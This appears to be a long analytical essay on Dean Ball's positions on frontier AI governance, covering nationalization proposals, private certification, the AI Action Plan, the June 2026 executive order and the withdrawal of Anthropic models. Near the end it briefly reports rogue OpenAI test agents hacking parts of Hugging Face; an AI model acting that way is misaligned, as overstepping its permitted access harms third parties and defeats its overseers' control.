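In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argued that the government should take over the two companies if they fail. They said the labs' products are useful but may never be profitable, because models lose their value within months and open competitors give away similar ones. Under their proposal, the government would turn the companies' research arms into something like national labs, with oversight from Congress, and their data centres would become utilities under local or regional ownership.

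Schneier and Sanders want the labs to stop pursuing AGI and make AI more useful to society, so their plan would not be a government AGI project. They would put researchers on civil service pay and let the dissatisfied leave, which raises the recruitment problem behind the capacity claim. They disagree most with Ball over their wish for models "aligned to democratic values rather than corporate profits", because he doesn't want officials deciding a model's values. Open models and locally owned computing would partly address his objection, because no single office would control everything. One commenter on Schneier's blog thought the plan sounded logical but saw no sign that the current government would use the labs for the common good.

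Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who writes about national security, wants the government to take over the labs without waiting for a market failure. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, reprinted a column from 30 October and added that the labs' owners should get no compensation. He sees this as a question of sovereignty. He pointed out that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Outsiders don't know enough about what happens inside the labs to tell whether such warnings are honest or marketing. This is a strong argument against leaving the companies alone, because few companies in other industries could say such things about their own products and keep selling them.

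Ackerman's proposed method is weaker. He would use the Defense Production Act, but the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Any president could also use the act, and Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with it in February to get the two limits removed. Ackerman is also alarmed that the labs are embedding themselves in the security state. He hopes a revived American left would carry out the seizure, so his plan depends on who wins elections, whereas Ball wants arrangements that would be safe under a president he distrusts.

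### Ball's alternatives

If the labs stay private, someone still has to restrain them. Ball told Wiblin that "the most successful conquerors of the modern era are business enterprises, not countries". He was explaining why an AI that wanted power would probably seek it by creating economic value rather than by force, but the same reasoning suggests that a company with the best AI could become very powerful without breaking any law.

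Ball relies first on markets and liability, the right of injured people to sue. He told Mounk that liability leads companies to build in safeguards but works badly for rare catastrophes, because bankrupting a lab wouldn't undo a pandemic. He supports transparency laws like California's SB 53 for those risks. If the dangers became severe enough, he could imagine a "government-blessed private actor" testing the labs' safeguards against standards the labs had not written.

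In a 2025 paper on private governance, Ball proposed that the government authorize and oversee private bodies that certify frontier labs. Labs could choose to join, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This would keep day-to-day supervision out of a single federal office that interest groups could capture. But it would also remove some of the liability that Ball relies on to keep companies careful. Competing certifiers might go easy on the labs that pay them, as credit-rating agencies did with issuers of mortgage securities before 2008. A certified lab could also still dominate the economy.

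Also in 2025, Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed regulating frontier AI by company rather than by model. Many proposals apply once the computing power used to train a model passes a threshold. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, regulation would instead depend on features of the developer, such as how much it spends on AI research. This would spare small companies and cover what a large lab does with models it has not released. Regulating the company also comes closer to addressing the problem of private power, but the proposal is meant to manage the risks of a lab's work and would not cap the lab's wealth or market share.

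Ball told Lambert that in the coming fight over AI "you have to have an insurance policy", and that open-weight models are that policy. If Washington took over the leading labs or bullied them into compliance, people could still run models that no company or official could switch off. He thought the attack on Anthropic would increase demand for open-weight models, especially abroad, where governments already feared that an American president might disable the models behind their public services.

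By Ball's own account, though, open models offer the weakest insurance when it may matter most. He was "fairly bearish" on them for the next five years, and in 2025 he forecast superintelligence in five to ten years. Nobody has worked out who would pay for open models at the frontier. Sovereign wealth funds and pension funds could form a global consortium, but Ball called that a socialist outcome and said he was not a big fan. He preferred a financial market for computing power, in which developers could buy capacity much as companies buy electricity. This would help people without trillions of dollars to produce AI. Open models also give up what Anthropic was fighting for, because a developer that publishes its weights has no practical way to stop an army from using them for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

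The most direct remedy for those dangers is a law that limits what the state may do with AI, whoever builds it. Ball wrote in the Hyperdimensional essay that such limits would be "of paramount importance". A national laboratory under a strict surveillance law might threaten liberty less than private labs that sell to an unrestrained government. But in the same essay he called the notion of passing a law in America "increasingly a joke". That is also a problem for his own proposals, since Congress would have to pass a law to give certified labs federal protection from lawsuits.

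## The AI Action Plan and the federal controls that followed

Ball helped write the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which gives federal agencies dozens of tasks but doesn't direct any of them to train a frontier model.

### What the plan asks government to do

Many of the tasks would make the government a better customer. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's shared purchasing, would run a "procurement toolbox" that lets any agency choose among several companies' models. Agencies would provide access to frontier language models, along with training, to every employee whose work could benefit. A talent exchange would let agencies short of data scientists or software engineers borrow them quickly from other agencies. These measures address some of the procurement and staffing problems that Ball described after he left.

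One purchasing rule has a different aim and limits federal contracts to developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Buying on those terms lets the government influence how companies align their models, which is a milder form of the power over alignment that Ball objected to when he spoke to Mounk.

Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, would also work with developers to check their models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would examine Chinese models for hidden backdoors and Communist Party talking points. To keep this testing strong, the plan asks agencies to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. This is the closest the plan comes to staffing a government lab, though the recruits would assess models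 that others had built.

For academics, the plan backs the National AI Research Resource, a computing scheme that Ball had supported in 2024. According to his website biography, he co-chaired the steering committee of the resource's pilot while he was in government. The plan asks for a "lean" operation and more access to private companies' computers, which falls short of the public cloud he had once wanted. It also backs the financial market for computing power that Ball prefers, because large buyers must often sign long contracts with giant cloud providers, which most academics and many startups can't afford.

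Finally, the government would be a security partner. Agencies would write standards for data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. The military would negotiate agreements with cloud companies for "priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". Ball was presumably thinking of this passage when he later spoke of the military commandeering data centres, though it describes contracts signed in advance. According to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview, in March 2026 he favoured using the Defense Production Act to give the government priority on computing power in emergencies, rather than seizing AI companies. The labs would stay in charge of their own research under either the contracts or this use of the Act.

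The plan does have the government pay for AI research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, would run a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, and other agencies would invest in new approaches to AI. But the federal role in innovation is to "create the conditions where private-sector-led innovation can flourish". Eight months earlier, the U.S.-China Commission had recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme, but the administration chose a different course. That choice is consistent with the capacity claim but doesn't establish it, because officials may have seen no reason to pay for something that companies were already funding.

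### How much of the plan is Ball's

Ball describes himself as the plan's primary staff drafter. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the plan's authors as Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, the three officials who signed its introduction. Both descriptions can be right, because a staff drafter writes for superiors who decide what to publish. Other agencies also had to clear the text. A sentence in the plan is therefore weak evidence of what Ball believes, unless he has made the same point in his own name.

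He has done so on private leadership of AI development and on the market for computing power. In June 2026 he also wrote that he had warned about catastrophic risks while at the White House and that his contributions to the plan covered them.

The plan would steer federal AI funding away from states with "burdensome" AI rules but leave states free to pass "prudent" ones. Ball wrote a year later that some officials and their allies had treated modest state transparency laws as a bigger threat than AI catastrophes. He regretted not countering them more forcefully from inside. He didn't say whether their view had shaped any part of the plan, and the text alone doesn't show whether it had.

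The plan is also in tension with the capacity claim, since telling agencies to hire, buy and test better makes little sense if they can't improve. LawAI, a legal research institute, praised the plan's measures for responding to AI incidents and called this kind of capacity-building crucial. Ball could reply that a competent buyer or tester needs far fewer specialists than a frontier lab does. That reply is consistent, but it treats bad procurement and weak technical staffing as faults that an administration can correct.

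### The June 2026 order and the withdrawn models

In spring 2026 the administration was worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at hacking. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate among officials, who weighed fears that advanced models would speed up cyberattacks against a reluctance to regulate.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It set up a process for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Agencies had until 1 August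 to work out the details, as Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) explain in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

The scheme was supposed to be voluntary. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* notes that the order prohibits any mandatory licensing or preclearance. But another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), asked whether officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which models the scheme covered, because classified tests would determine that.

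On 5 June the White House issued a national security memorandum that set out a policy to "accelerate the development and use of AI", according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI then limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

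*The Once and Future Fable 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that more than 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos while the public still had neither Fable nor GPT-5.6. The department then lifted its controls on both Anthropic models, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

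Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department never explained the controls. But Anthropic said it had worked with regulators to strengthen its safeguards, and it added a classifier that blocks attempts to exploit software flaws, Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. Officials evidently had a specific danger in mind, though they never told the public how much protection against it would be enough.

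### Ball's complaint in "What Should Be Done"

Ball responded while the models were still restricted. His Hyperdimensional essay *What Should Be Done* makes 35 numbered points, including the one about $100 billion data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation lists it under 26 June 2026.

Ball wrote that he had argued, when Trump signed the order, that it really created an involuntary licensing regime, and that events had proved him right. Before he announced his move to OpenAI, he had made a similar point about the White House stopping Anthropic from expanding access to Mythos. He called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to MindStudio's *Dean Ball on Claude Mythos*.

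Ball was right that the country now had licensing in practice, but he attributed too much of this to the order. The government removed Fable with export controls and restricted GPT-5.6 with a request, and the framework the order called for was not due until August. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, also concluded that licensing existed in practice.

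He complained mainly that nobody, including the people who granted licences, knew how to get one. He thought officials could not name the safety practices that would make them comfortable with releasing a model as capable as Mythos. He knew of nobody in the administration with frontier AI experience. CAISI had recently hired a director who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, but senior officials fired him within days. Its other staff had reportedly spent much of the crisis under a stop-work order that barred them from even communicating with other agencies.

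Ball predicted that the government would answer every request for a general release with "no" until it had a standard. This was too strong, since the government cleared Fable within a week without publishing a standard. But the clearance did little to address his wider worry about unpredictability, because other labs could not learn from it what their own models would have to pass. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

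Ball attributed the missing standard mostly to inexperience and the difficulty of the subject. A contributor to *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access*, another LessWrong discussion, suspected that the confusion was deliberate, because an administration keeps the most freedom to act when it publishes no rules. If so, the episode is evidence of officials' intentions more than their abilities, and so bears on the legitimacy claim.

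Ball also argued that delay was expensive, because it uses up the few profitable months in which a lab recovers a significant part of a model's training cost. He gave no figures, but if a model has four such months, the 19 days that Fable was unavailable would use up about a sixth of them. He thought a market panic was possible and could spread to the nuclear, gas and battery projects that depend on expected demand from AI.

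He also argued for wide release on safety grounds. Fable had launched with very strict safeguards, some of which he disliked, and he thought Anthropic could have loosened or improved them quickly by watching how large numbers of people used the model. Keeping the model from the public removed that source of evidence. He also warned that if only a narrow group had access to frontier AI, it would probably consist of people and institutions that were already powerful, including the federal government. Ball was writing about release restrictions, but this objection applies more strongly to a classified AGI project, which would concentrate access even more.

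### The remedies he proposed

Ball called the government's concerns about catastrophic risk serious and legitimate. He proposed starting from the safety frameworks that the labs already write. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring the labs to publish these frameworks, and he proposed making those laws federal.

Someone would then have to check that the labs kept to their frameworks. Ball worried particularly about what the labs would do out of public view as they used more of their computing power to have AI build better AI. He wanted expert auditors, perhaps assisted by AI that could monitor a lab continuously. Separate bodies could specialize in cyber risks, biological risks and the labs' internal governance.

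He gave three reasons for making the auditors private. First, they could pay far more than the government does and buy computing power quickly, while many federal agencies could not lawfully act as quickly or flexibly. Second, he doubted that agencies would invent new auditing methods. Third, foreign governments might trust a private body more than one tied to American politics. The first two reasons come closest in the essay to the capacity claim, but they concern inspecting labs rather than building AGI.

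As in his 2025 paper on private governance, the government would approve the auditors and could protect certified labs from some lawsuits. It could also buy only from certified labs, or require the largest labs to be certified. That requirement would itself be a licence to operate, which suggests that Ball objects less to licensing than to officials approving models one at a time by unknown standards. He also prefers regulating the company because future models may change weekly, or even in real time, and differ for every user, which would leave officials with no fixed product to approve.

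Ball admitted that auditors would at first check labs against rules the labs had written. He argued that nobody yet knew how to write excellent rules and that the labs were best placed to try. Experience might later produce a common standard, and he was neutral on whether private bodies or a government agency should write it. The national security agencies would still test models for the threats they understood best.

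In March, Ball had joked about Congress passing a law. By June, he thought Congress had a serious bipartisan proposal close to his own, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Even so, he was planning for the next 6 to 18 months, expected the improvised system to last for at least the next few months, and had no quick replacement for it.

Ball's new job at OpenAI complicates his argument, because the restrictions were delaying revenue from the company's newest model. He had announced the job on 18 June, eight days before the essay's date, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Ball opened the essay by saying that nothing in it was OpenAI's view, and he pointed out that he did not work there yet. He also acknowledged that OpenAI, Anthropic and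 Google had all expressed support for something like his proposal. He gave no numbers for the cost of delay, so readers have good reason to want an independent estimate.

### Security and the case for binding rules

The administration had a reason to restrict models before it had a good standard for deciding which ones to restrict. Once a model that can find and exploit software flaws is widely available, attackers can use it while defenders are still repairing their systems. Waiting therefore risked attacks that officials couldn't undo, whereas they could later lift a restriction that proved unnecessary.

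Other critics thought the June order was too weak. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said AI companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily". Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed Trump's recognition of the threat but complained that a voluntary order did almost nothing to protect Americans, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*.

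Binding rules could also answer some of Ball's complaints. A licensing law could require published criteria, set a deadline for each decision and let companies appeal. The June restrictions had the force of licensing without these protections. According to Ball, however, Congress would have to write criteria that nobody fully understands and that might be out of date within months.

Events later in the year strengthened the security argument. In July, hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and in October a hacker used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson. The July incident counts especially against the argument that the labs know best how to write safety rules, and it involved OpenAI, which Ball had just joined.

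Ball said in his October lecture at Harvard that he expected such incidents to get worse, and that much of AI governance would be "built in a state of crisis". In the version he published in November, he described an urgent effort to repair critical flaws that frontier AI had found in the internet's core infrastructure. He expected each new dangerous capability to set off another such rush. Repeated crises make it harder to build institutions patiently, as he had proposed in June, and make the panicked government takeover he feared in March more likely.

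At Harvard, he also discussed whether people would keep control of their institutions. If companies run by AI began to outcompete human ones, he said, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window." This concession bears on the legitimacy claim because private property is one of those tenets, and his defence of Anthropic against the Pentagon relied on it.

### Judging models and building them

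The June episode is fairly good evidence that the administration was unprepared to judge frontier models. Its 2025 plan put CAISI in charge of testing them and called for leading researchers to do the work. Ball says that when testing became urgent, the administration dismissed CAISI's new director and sidelined the staff. He is the source for much of this account and had an interest in the outcome, but the unexplained controls on Anthropic's models are consistent with it.

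The June dispute is much weaker evidence about whether the government could build such models. To judge a model, officials must decide how much danger is acceptable and predict what millions of people will do with it. Ball thinks nobody, including the labs, knows how to do this well yet. A team trying to build a more capable model can at least measure its progress on tests of coding or mathematics. The team also needs chips, data and engineers, and the dispute did not test whether the government could assemble them.

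The CAISI appointment counts against one part of the capacity claim, because the government recruited someone with experience at two frontier labs despite the pay. Senior officials then removed him, and the same thing could happen to the head of a government AGI project. The case supports Ball's doubts about political management more than his doubts about recruitment.

A government that set out to build AGI would also have to judge it. If it paid OpenAI or Anthropic to do the work, it would need people who could tell whether the contractor was making good progress and whether the result was safe to use. If it built the system itself, it would have to judge the safety of its own work while under a deadline and with its reputation at stake. A government with poor judgement might still be able to build AGI, but the result would be more dangerous.
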